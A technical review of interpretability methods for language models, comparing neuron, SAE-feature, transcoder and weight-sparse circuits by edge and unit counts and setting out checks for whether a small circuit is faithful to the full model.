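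This comparison uses a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents. The original version, trained on final predictions, never came within the limit, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so Yan and colleagues trained the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output instead. That makes the comparison possible, but it tests the modified method on a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues designed theirs for a whole model.

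The earlier comparison of 12,303 edges with 184,320 used the sparser SWD, whose loss was 0.0078 higher than the transcoder's. That gap is almost eight times the limit, so the result is not matched. The comparison also came from a check with zero ablation, while the main experiments use mean ablation. It illustrates how far the number of edges can fall when a researcher accepts a slightly worse copy of the matrix.

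### Is an edge count fair to the other methods?

SWD directly limits the number of nonzero weights. Transcoder and subcomponent training only discourages active units and does not push individual weights to exactly zero. Counting edges therefore favors SWD, much as the CE measure favored the subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues.

Part of this advantage arises because a matched SWD unit has on average 2.5 times fewer edges than a fully connected transcoder feature. SWD would therefore have a 2.5-fold advantage even if both methods needed the same number of units. For the sparser SWD, the factor is 5, which accounts for most of the 15-fold difference in the zero-ablation example.

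Counting nonzero weights may also exaggerate how connected a transcoder feature is, because a weight of 0.0001 counts the same as a weight of 1. If 80% of the weights in each feature could be deleted without changing the transcoder's behaviour, its 184,320 edges would fall to 36,864. That is three times as many as SWD's, instead of 15 times. Pruning the other methods' weights before counting, or training a transcoder with sparse weights, would show how much of the gap remains.

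Yan and colleagues partly address the issue with the dense control mentioned earlier, which splits the matrix either by singular value decomposition (SVD) or along random directions, with ten seeds for the random version. Both versions needed more edges than SWD to reach the same sufficiency and necessity, so splitting a matrix into pieces isn't enough to get a small edge count.

Every dense piece has 3,840 edges by construction, which makes this result less surprising. The unit counts are more informative because they don't depend on the number of edges per piece. SWD needed fewer units than either control in most cases, though not on name completion or at low levels of necessity on the Python documentation task. It also needed fewer units than the transcoders and subcomponents in the GPT-2 experiment. SWD's advantage is therefore not entirely due to counting edges.

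Unit counts are also biased toward decompositions with fewer total units. SWD splits this matrix into 768 units, while the smaller transcoder has 3,072 features. In the zero-ablation example, about 16 SWD units and 48 transcoder features are each roughly 2% of the units available.

The choice of what to replace also affects the ranking. The main experiment replaces a single matrix, which is a linear step, while transcoders normally replace a whole MLP, including its nonlinear function. When Yan and colleagues replaced the whole MLP, SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and of unit counts. The evidence for SWD is strongest for tracing individual connections through a single matrix.

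### Replacing all of GPT-2

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and compared the result with a weight-sparse model trained from scratch. Both models have about 26.77 million nonzero weights in those matrices, just under a third of the original number.

With so many matrices replaced, small errors add up, and SWD alone had a CE loss of 3.90. Yan and colleagues then adjusted the remaining weights to improve the model's predictions, keeping every zero in place. This lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the weight-sparse model. SWD used 20.6 million tokens in all, and the weight-sparse model used 2.88 billion. The SWD figure leaves out the original training of GPT-2, so it counts only the tokens needed to convert an existing model.

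The SWD circuits and the weight-sparse model's circuits needed similar numbers of edges on two tasks, choosing a larger number and choosing a pronoun. On name completion and Python documentation, ablating the weight-sparse model's circuits hardly lowered the model's score, and sometimes raised it. The SWD circuits passed this necessity test on all four tasks.

This could mean that SWD finds better circuits, but there are at least two other explanations. First, the weight-sparse model may never have learned the tasks. The adversarial-training study first trained a GPT-2-sized model from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens, and that model reached only 55.4% accuracy on name completion, close to guessing. The weight-sparse model was trained on less than a third as much text. Second, Yan and colleagues allowed only MLP channels in the circuits, while SWD also has units in the attention matrices. Name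 completion depends heavily on attention heads, so removing MLP channels may leave most of the mechanism in place.

Yan and colleagues also evaluated the weight-sparse model before it had finished training, after 2.88 billion of a planned 5 billion tokens, when its number of nonzero weights matched SWD's. They left out the sparse activations that Gao and colleagues used. The experiment is good evidence that a sparse version of GPT-2 can be made from the existing model with little compute, but weak evidence about which approach gives better circuits.

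### A checklist for published comparisons

- What does each method replace? A method built for whole MLPs or whole models may do badly on a single matrix.
- How does the paper define size? If the ranking changes when units, edges or parameters are counted instead, the conclusion applies only to the count that produced it.
- What was each method trained to minimise? If one of them was trained on the very quantity on the plot, look for a second comparison with matched objectives, and check what else the new training changed.
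- How good were the rebuilt models before pruning? Check the exact settings behind the headline number, because they may not be the matched ones.
- Does the whole curve support the claim? An area depends on its axis and can hide failure at the sizes a person could read. A faithfulness target depends on the sizes tested just above and below it.
- Is the gap larger than the variation between seeds and between sets of prompts? Several models compared with one control are not fully independent evidence.
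- Did the researchers choose their settings and edges on different prompts from those they report?
- How did they assemble the circuit from its ranked edges, and does the result survive another way of doing it?
- How do an empty circuit and a random circuit of the same size score?
- Can the full model do the task? If it can't, a necessity score says nothing about the circuit.

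## Why neuron circuits and feature circuits give different counts

One group found that a circuit needs about as many neurons as SAE features, while another found that it needs ten times as many. Much of this apparent conflict probably comes from how each group chose and counted its units.

### What counts as a neuron

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that circuits made of SAE features needed far fewer units than circuits made of neurons. This fitted the common view that neurons are poor units of analysis.

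The results of earlier comparisons between neuron circuits and feature circuits depended on how they defined a neuron. Arora and colleagues point out that these comparisons used the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons instead of the entries of its hidden vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden vector has 14,336 entries and the output has 4,096.

Each hidden neuron writes to nearly every output entry. If a single neuron encodes that a subject is plural, preserving its effect takes one hidden entry but up to 4,096 output entries. The nonlinear function also acts on each hidden entry separately, which encourages features to line up with individual hidden entries, but nothing similar happens to the output entries.

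### Two changes that close the gap

Arora and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on the subject-verb agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used. The benchmark has four sentence templates. The simplest has only a subject, and the harder ones add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which must be followed by "have" rather than "has". For each template, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose the units and 40 other pairs to test them.

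The researchers averaged each unit's attribution over the 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the activations of the rest with their means. They repeated this with different numbers of units kept. When the units were hidden neurons, the attention heads kept running, so the neuron counts don't include them.

The first comparison used integrated gradients, the same kind of slope averaging that EAP-IG uses. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

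They then switched to relevance patching, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged but treats the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and part of the nonlinear function as constants when calculating slopes. It also halves the slope wherever two signals are multiplied, as in Llama's gated MLPs. Suppose two signals are 2 and 3 times the input. At an input of 1, their product is 6 and its slope is 12, so multiplying input by slope gives 12, twice the actual output. Halving the slope gives the correct total of 6.

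| Units | With integrated gradients | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output entries | About 100 times as many as hidden neurons | Better faithfulness |
| Hidden neurons | Somewhat more than SAE features | About 200, similar to SAE features |
| SAE features of MLP outputs | Somewhat fewer than hidden neurons | Slight improvement |

With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect. Most of the reduction came from using hidden neurons, and the attribution method closed the remaining gap. Relevance patching helped neurons more than it helped SAE features, so a comparison using only integrated gradients would have favoured the features.

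Arora and colleagues got similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Circuits of hidden neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, and were competitive with circuits of SAE features. Using a wider SAE in the 2B model made little difference. All these results are for subject-verb agreement, so other tasks could give a different ratio.

The figure of 200 also counts a neuron once for each token position where the circuit uses it. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 appears at three token positions, so it counts as three nodes. The number of distinct neurons is therefore smaller than the number of nodes.

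Edge counts are much larger than unit counts. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, which form about 500,000 pairs, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but it is about 20% of 500,000. They counted edges only for neurons, so their finding that neurons and features are equally sparse applies to units, not edges.

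### A tenfold difference in Gemma-2-2B

Li and Subramani compared neurons with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B on six tasks, including addition, name completion and multiple-choice science questions. Their feature circuits averaged 226 features, and their neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons.

The two kinds of circuit were about equally important to the model's performance. On four tasks, necessity ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 for features and from 0.61 to 1.03 for neurons. On the other two, it was near zero for both. Li and Subramani also measured specificity, which is how much more a task's accuracy falls when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. The difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

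The paper concludes that feature circuits perform similarly to neuron circuits with about a tenth as many units. It also describes its Gemma results as consistent with the finding that neuron circuits are as sparse as feature circuits. The specificity results may be compatible with that finding, but a tenfold difference in size is not, unless the two studies measured size differently.

They did, in several ways:

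| | Arora and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | Integrated gradients and relevance patching | EAP-IG for the reported sizes |
| How they choose units | Highest average attribution over 300 pairs | Top 10% on each prompt, then those chosen on at least half of 1,000 prompts |
| Same unit at several positions | Counted separately | Counted once |
| What the SAEs describe | MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream | The residual stream after each layer |
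| SAE error | A node that the circuit can include | Fixed at its original value |
| Main test | Faithfulness and completeness at many sizes | Necessity and specificity at set percentages |

### How the selection rule could produce the gap

The rule for choosing units could account for most of the tenfold difference. Li and Subramani take the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000 per prompt. For features, they take the top 10% of only those whose activation differs between the original prompt and its contrasting version. Most features are inactive on both prompts, so only 10,700 to 31,100 qualify, and the top 10% is 1,070 to 3,110.

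The list of neurons for each prompt is therefore 8 to 22 times as long as the list of features, regardless of what the units do in the model. The next step keeps only the units that appear on at least half of the lists, which leaves 2,242 neurons and 226 features. The difference in list length alone could easily produce this tenfold gap.

The comparison also changes with the choice of denominator:

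| Measure | Features | Neurons | Neurons compared with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the circuit | 226 | 2,242 | 10 times as many |
| Share of all units | 0.05% | 0.94% | 18 times as high |
| Share of units eligible on a prompt | 0.7% to 2.1% | 0.94% | About the same |

The second row uses the 425,984 features in all 26 SAEs. There are more features than neurons in total, but far fewer are eligible on any one prompt.

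A fairer test would start with lists of similar length. The top 1% of neurons is about 2,400 neurons, which is within the range for the top 10% of features. Li and Subramani ran both settings but discuss neuron and feature circuits only at equal percentages. If ablating the smaller neuron circuits did nearly as much damage, most of the 2,242 neurons would be unnecessary. If it did much less, that would be good evidence that features concentrate the computation in fewer units.

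Keeping only units that recur across prompts can also remove the ones that matter most. On name completion, ablating the 256 shared features left the model's accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which reduces its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. Counting the shared features therefore doesn't measure how many features the model needs for the task.

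### Other differences between the two studies

The attribution method could matter too, since relevance patching helped neurons more than features in the agreement experiments. Li and Subramani repeated their Gemma experiments with relevance patching and found broadly similar patterns, but they don't report the number of features in those circuits. Their rule fixes how many units are listed for each prompt, so a better method could change the circuit's size only by changing how often the same units recur across prompts.

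SAE error affects the two studies differently. Arora and colleagues count each error node they include as one unit, even though it can carry everything the SAE failed to reconstruct at that location, so their feature circuits could look smaller than they are. Li and Subramani never ablate or count the error, although their SAEs leave as much as 53% of the variance unexplained in one layer. Information in the error survives when they ablate the features, so the features may look less necessary than they would otherwise. This is unlikely to explain why they found so few features.

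The effect of the SAEs' location is harder to assess. A residual-stream feature can summarise the outputs of many neurons and attention heads in earlier layers, which would make feature circuits smaller. But the same information may also appear as a separate feature after each of several layers, which would make them larger. Applying the same selection rule to SAEs on MLP outputs would help separate these effects. Li and Subramani tried wider SAEs on three tasks, but they report consistency and necessity for these SAEs, not circuit size.

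### Neurons and transcoders with equal numbers of active units

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, avoids unequal lists by comparing neurons and transcoder features at the same L0. At each token, it keeps the neurons with the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A neuron's activation in a gated MLP can be strongly positive or negative, so the paper treats the two signs as separate units.

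Simply removing the other neurons worked badly in Gemma 3 4B. The KL divergence was high and the normalised reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. Training a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output brought the KL below that of the transcoders, although reconstruction remained substantially worse. Adding a direct connection from the layer's input improved reconstruction but not KL.

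The KL comparison isn't fully matched, because the linear maps were trained to minimise KL as well as reconstruction error, while transcoders normally aren't trained on KL. Giving the transcoders a similar correction would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

Neurons and transcoders ranked differently on the replacement score, which measures the share of influence in an attribution graph that avoids error nodes. On 30 prompts, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons when L0 was between 10 and 100, but TopK transcoders did not. The choice between neurons and transcoders therefore depends on whether a researcher wants the rebuilt model to predict like the original or a graph with little unexplained input.

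Circuits with equal L0 can also have different numbers of edges. In Gemma 3 4B, the residual stream has 2,560 entries. A gated neuron reads them with two sets of weights and writes with a third, so it has 7,680 weights, while an ordinary transcoder feature has 5,120. With 64 active units in a layer, that is about 492,000 weights for neurons and 328,000 for transcoder features. The linear map doesn't change the neurons' total, because it only replaces each neuron's write weights with the same number of new ones. The direct connection from the input adds about 6.6 million weights, regardless of how many neurons are active.

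### Where the two kinds of unit coincide

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write weights both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. They made up only 6% and 37% of the dictionary, respectively, but were active far more often than other features.

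In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes. Neuron circuits and transcoder circuits should therefore be most alike in later layers, where many of their units are nearly the same.

Using transcoder features instead of neurons may reduce the number of units in a circuit more in early layers, especially for narrow concepts. The paper tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, and selected the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase. The feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never did. A circuit that depends on such a phrase might therefore need several neurons in place of one feature.

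The paper also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the original MLP, which tests connections as well as units. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The other features improve reconstruction but contribute little to matching the MLP's response to small changes in its input. In later layers, pruned neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder, though the test favours them because they are part of the reference MLP.

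### Discarding weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested neuron sparsity without limiting the test to a particular task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many small networks called experts and only a few run for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9%, which would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06.

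The percentage refers only to the experts chosen for each token. The test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons per layer in those experts and left intact another expert that runs at every token (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). If the model has 40 layers, like the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the test kept 12,800 neurons per token, plus all those in the intact expert.

The 12,800 neurons far outnumber the 200 in the agreement circuits, but they have to support every prediction the model makes, while an agreement circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb. The test also ranks neurons by activation size, which required more units than attribution did in the earlier comparison of pruning methods. A better ranking might preserve the same loss with fewer neurons.

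Larger models look sparser by percentage but less sparse by count. inneratom-ai applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, the 27B model, but the number rose about twentyfold, to about 287,000 of that model's 1.33 million neurons.

An explanation with more neurons isn't necessarily proportionally harder to understand. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact, so a researcher may be able to group them.

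The Goodfire result doesn't establish that the connections between neurons are sparse. Keeping 320 neurons instead of 4,096 in each of two layers reduces the number of possible connections between the layers from 16.8 million to 102,400. Finding out how many of those connections matter would require ablating them as well.

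## Testing whether a small circuit is the one the model uses

A small circuit can have a good faithfulness score and still work differently from the model. The searches described earlier select from thousands or millions of units and edges, and they optimize only for a small circuit and a low loss. With that much freedom, a search can find a solution that the full model doesn't use.

### How removed parts can cancel

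Suppose three components affect a model's preference for the right answer. The main one adds 2, component A adds 1 and component B adds −1, so the total is 2. Removing A and B together leaves the total at 2. Removing only A lowers it to 1, and removing only B raises it to 3.

A search that ablates everything outside the circuit at once would drop both A and B and return a circuit with one component. But A and B both affect the output in the full model, so an account of how the model reaches 2 has to include them.

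More components give a search more ways to do this. Suppose ten components outside the circuit each add 1, another ten each add −1, and their effects simply add up. There are about a million subsets of these twenty components, and 184,756 of them sum to zero. The damage from removing components depends heavily on which ones go:

| Components removed | Change in output |
|---|---|
| All twenty | 0 |
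| A random half | Typically about 2, up or down |
| The ten that each add 1 | −10 |

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for decompositions of a model's weights. Parts count as inactive only if the output stays the same when researchers remove them fully or partly, in any combination. Under this rule, A and B are both active. The rule also excludes lookup tables like the one described earlier. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the random removals that Bushnaq and colleagues later used in training.

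### A replication of the weight-sparse results

A 2026 post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looks for this kind of problem in the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. Its author trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One is dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three have 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, which is between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their total.

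The author pruned these models on three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when mia was at the park,"
- choosing "him" or "her" when there are two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- choosing a question mark or a full stop at the end of a sentence.

The original result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, this was true of only two of the three sparse models, and the difference was smaller. The models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is less controlled than the original. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but further tests suggested that the models did not use them.

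### A circuit for a nonsense task

The author changed the single-name task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. For example, the target after "when rita went to the woods," was a second "when", although the resulting sentence makes no sense.

Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the nonsense word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit. Someone who saw only its size and loss would have no reason to suspect that pruning had created the behaviour.

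### Missing attention patterns and changed roles

The circuit for the real single-name task uses one attention head. In the full model, this head finds the name by attending strongly to it from the last token. The pruned circuit contains none of the nodes that determine where the head attends, so the head can't pick out the name and attends equally to every token instead. The circuit still gets the right answer because the remaining nodes carry a strong signal at the name and almost none elsewhere. In an eight-token prompt, the head would pass on an eighth of the name's signal and very little else.

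Some nodes also behaved differently after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-name task, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Two-name task, attention output | At the last token, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
| Punctuation task, MLP output | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | At the last token, doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question |

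The change in the first row may be fairly harmless. If the node is near zero for the other gender in each case, the two versions differ by a constant and still separate male from female names. The changes in the other two rows are more serious, because in the pruned model the node carries information at the last token that it doesn't carry in the full model. A researcher who labeled these nodes using the pruned model would wrongly describe what they do in the full model.

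### Circuits that learn the wrong rule

The prompts used for pruning on the two-name task all had names of opposite genders, so two rules work on all of them. The first is to match the gender of the first name, and the second is to choose the opposite gender to the second name. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. For example, the training stories treat both Leo and Alex as male, so after "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

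The full model, with a residual stream of 3,072 entries, was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones. It must therefore rely mostly on the first name, although the drop of 8 percentage points means the second may have some influence.

Pruning was run 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 of the resulting circuits had a loss below 0.15. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they were using the second rule, while others did much better. Circuits with the same settings and similarly low loss on the pruning prompts can therefore behave in opposite ways on slightly different prompts.

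### The normalisation loophole

Pruning can also exploit layer normalisation, which divides a token's vector by a measure of its size. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole vector has size 50. After normalisation, their combined signal is 10 / 50 = 0.2. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes but shrinks the whole vector to size 4, the signal is 1 / 4 = 0.25, so one node appears to be enough even though the original signal came from ten.

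The vectors before the final normalisation were indeed smaller in the pruned models. To close the loophole, the author recorded the divisors in the full model and used them in the pruned one, much as attribution graphs do. In the example, the single node's signal would then be 1 / 50 = 0.02. Circuits became much larger at the same loss, so the loophole had accounted for a good part of the earlier circuits' small size.

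Fixing the divisors made circuits from the 3,072-entry model more faithful on same-gender prompts, but made circuits from a model with 1,024 entries less faithful. The author found this result surprising but still favours fixing the divisors. One possible reason for the result is that all 100 runs for a model shared the same pruning settings, which may by chance have worked well for one model and badly for the other.

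### What the critique applies to

The author limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm. The experiments don't show that weight-sparse training is a bad idea, and a better search method might find faithful circuits in the same models. Until someone repeats the size comparison with such a method, it is uncertain how much smaller the faithful circuits of weight-sparse models are.

The results may also not carry over fully to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation. The author switched to zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the single-name task. A commenter on the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes by the full model, a kind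 of evidence that the author's circuits lack.

A simple measure of faithfulness didn't settle whether the model uses these circuits. The author ranked the full model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the loss, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but the missing nodes were often active almost everywhere. The author suspects that these nodes only keep activations in their normal range, so a circuit may not need them to explain the task.

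### Removing the unimportant parts in the worst combination

In another comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposes a different test. After choosing which nodes to keep, researchers run a second search over the other nodes for the combination whose removal does the most damage. If the circuit is complete, removing even that combination should do little damage. The commenter suspects that cancelling ablations also affect recent work on neuron circuits, but hasn't checked.

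Bushnaq and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. They pruned the graph for "The princess lost" in two ways. One search only had to make the kept subcomponents predict "her", and it found a graph of six. The other also had to withstand random and worst-case removal of everything else, and it kept the 150 mentioned earlier. These are the probabilities of "her":

| What happens to the other subcomponents | Six-part graph | 150-part graph |
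|---|---|---|
| All stay in place (the original model) | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Suppressed together | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Reduced by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Reduced in the most damaging combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

A worst-case search of only four steps almost eliminated the six-part graph's prediction of "her", even though the graph does very well on the usual test and predicts "her" more strongly than the full model does. Its six subcomponents correspond closely to the most strongly connected ones in the larger graph's two main pathways, so the small graph is right to include them, but it leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions.

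Random removal didn't expose the problem here. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to prune a third graph, which had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case. The example with twenty components suggests that much of the damage from random removal cancels, because it removes some components that push the output up and others that push it down.

A second prompt, "<u, v", shows how joint removal can hide a step the model needs. The next token should be ">", to close the bracket, and the full model gives it a probability of 0.547. Without the outputs of the second attention layer at the last position, the probability falls to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same outputs from their pruned graph. When they suppressed everything outside the graph together, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the layer didn't matter. Under worst-case removal, it fell to 0.021, close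 to the full model's 0.015.

The 150-part graph has an advantage in the table because its search used the same kind of attack as the test. It is still incomplete, since its worst-case probability is below the original model's. The bracket experiment is better evidence than the table that worst-case removal makes the graph more faithful, because it compares the graph with an intervention on the full model.

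### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues also attacked their whole decomposition, allowing the attack to remove only subcomponents that it treats as unimportant at each token. They measured the KL divergence from the original model on 128 passages of 512 tokens:

| Steps in the attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

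Assigning equal probability to every token would give a KL of at most 10.8. With 160 steps, the attack therefore produces predictions far worse than this uniform guess, even though training specifically discouraged such predictions.

This matters for combining explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains one prompt and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still work on both. They won't if restoring subcomponents that are unimportant on the first prompt causes interference. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine this way.

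They argue, however, that complete robustness is too strict a goal. A model may contain many more small mechanisms than it uses on one input, and each unused one adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.3, which the model can tolerate. An attack that removes all the mechanisms that add −0.01 leaves a total of about 5. This changes the output completely, but it would be odd to conclude that all 1,000 mechanisms matter for this input.

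To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the attack use the same choice of removals for a whole batch of text. Noise that is positive on one input may be negative on another, so removals chosen to exploit the noise on one passage have little effect on the rest. In the example, the contributions of the 500 or so remaining mechanisms would typically add up to only about 0.2 on an unrelated input. The attack can still exploit a real flaw in the decomposition, because such a flaw can cause errors on many inputs at once.

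They suggest asking for robustness to the removals that people are likely to make in practice. For instance, someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology wants its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully answer how much robustness is enough. For now, a worst-case score is more useful for comparing circuits under the same attack than for deciding whether a circuit is robust enough.

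### Different circuits with the same score

Even a circuit that does the task perfectly may be one of many. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit for name completion in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all edges outside it set to zero. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Across eight other tasks and variants, the overlap between two successful circuits was between 5% and 11%.

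This overlap is larger than the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, out of about 32,500 in the model, although the paper describes it as close to chance. In 20 runs of the search with the penalty, the circuits averaged 929 edges and had 11 in common. Random circuits of that size would almost certainly have none in common. With those 11 edges alone, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

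Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once, but their own necessity test casts doubt on this. Removing the first circuit from the full model removes only 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. Either those 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed, which would make it another artifact of the search.

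They also found a circuit with three edges that is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head, then to the output. The circuit leaves out the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head can't attend selectively to a particular name. In the original analysis of this task by Wang and colleagues, the same head lowers the score of the name it attends to. With equal attention to every token, it could lower the wrong name's score more simply because that name appears twice. If so, the circuit uses a shortcut based on counting, much like the pronoun circuit that lost its attention pattern.

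Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This pattern is the reverse of the example with A and B. It is hard to explain because the edges form a chain, and removing any one of them should already break it.

Some of the variety comes from the choice of score, because fewer circuits satisfy a stricter one. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss that covered only the task, the least similar pair of name-completion circuits overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to match the model's full predictions, measured by KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 34%.

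Circuits with different edges can still use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using words of different frequencies. In the four larger models, the edges common to most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to use two rules depending on a cue. Their method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure, so it can detect a real difference. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

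Overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani compared circuits of attention heads and MLP layers found by two attribution methods. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while a single method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### Checks to run, in order

The list starts with checks on the search method and moves on to checks on a particular circuit.

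1. Run the search on a nonsense task. Keep the prompts, change the targets to words that the model wouldn't produce, and use the same search settings. Report the sizes of the real and nonsense circuits at the same loss. If they are similar, a small circuit is weak evidence about the model.

2. Run it on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing whether a result for a trained network exceeds what the same method finds in a randomised one, as Farnik and colleagues did for Jacobians. It also suggests partly trained models as a comparison. Finding some circuit in a random model doesn't make every circuit in a trained model spurious, so the comparison should cover size and loss, not just whether the search succeeds.

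3. Repeat the search with new seeds and equivalent prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in examples with the same meaning can change a circuit substantially. Compare what the circuits do on new prompts as well as which edges they share, because circuits with different edges may behave alike and circuits with equal losses may not.

4. Test the circuit on shifted prompts. The most useful prompts are those on which two plausible rules disagree, such as the same-gender prompts above. The circuit should match the full model, including its mistakes. Check the worst cases too. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, and found that the circuits for name completion and Python documentation failed to match it. A circuit also has to work on its original prompts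 before a shift can reveal much. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, one name-completion circuit had a faithfulness of −0.62 on prompts with three people, but it had scored only 0.07 on the two-person prompts used to find it.

5. Test necessity by removing the circuit from the full model. Compare the damage with that from a random set of the same size and from another task's circuit. Li and Subramani found that some circuits of heads and MLP layers beat the random set but not the other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Such a circuit may contain parts that the model needs for almost everything. Remove units in groups as well as singly, since one may make up for the loss of another.

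6. Attack the parts outside the circuit. Search for the most damaging combination of full and partial removals, using the same combination on many prompts so that the attack can't rely on noise in one of them. Report the results for several numbers of steps, because a short attack may miss serious damage. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part graph shows why this check is worth running even after a circuit has done well on new prompts. It gave "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The lady lost", a prompt that the search hadn't used, and still failed an attack of four steps on the original prompt.
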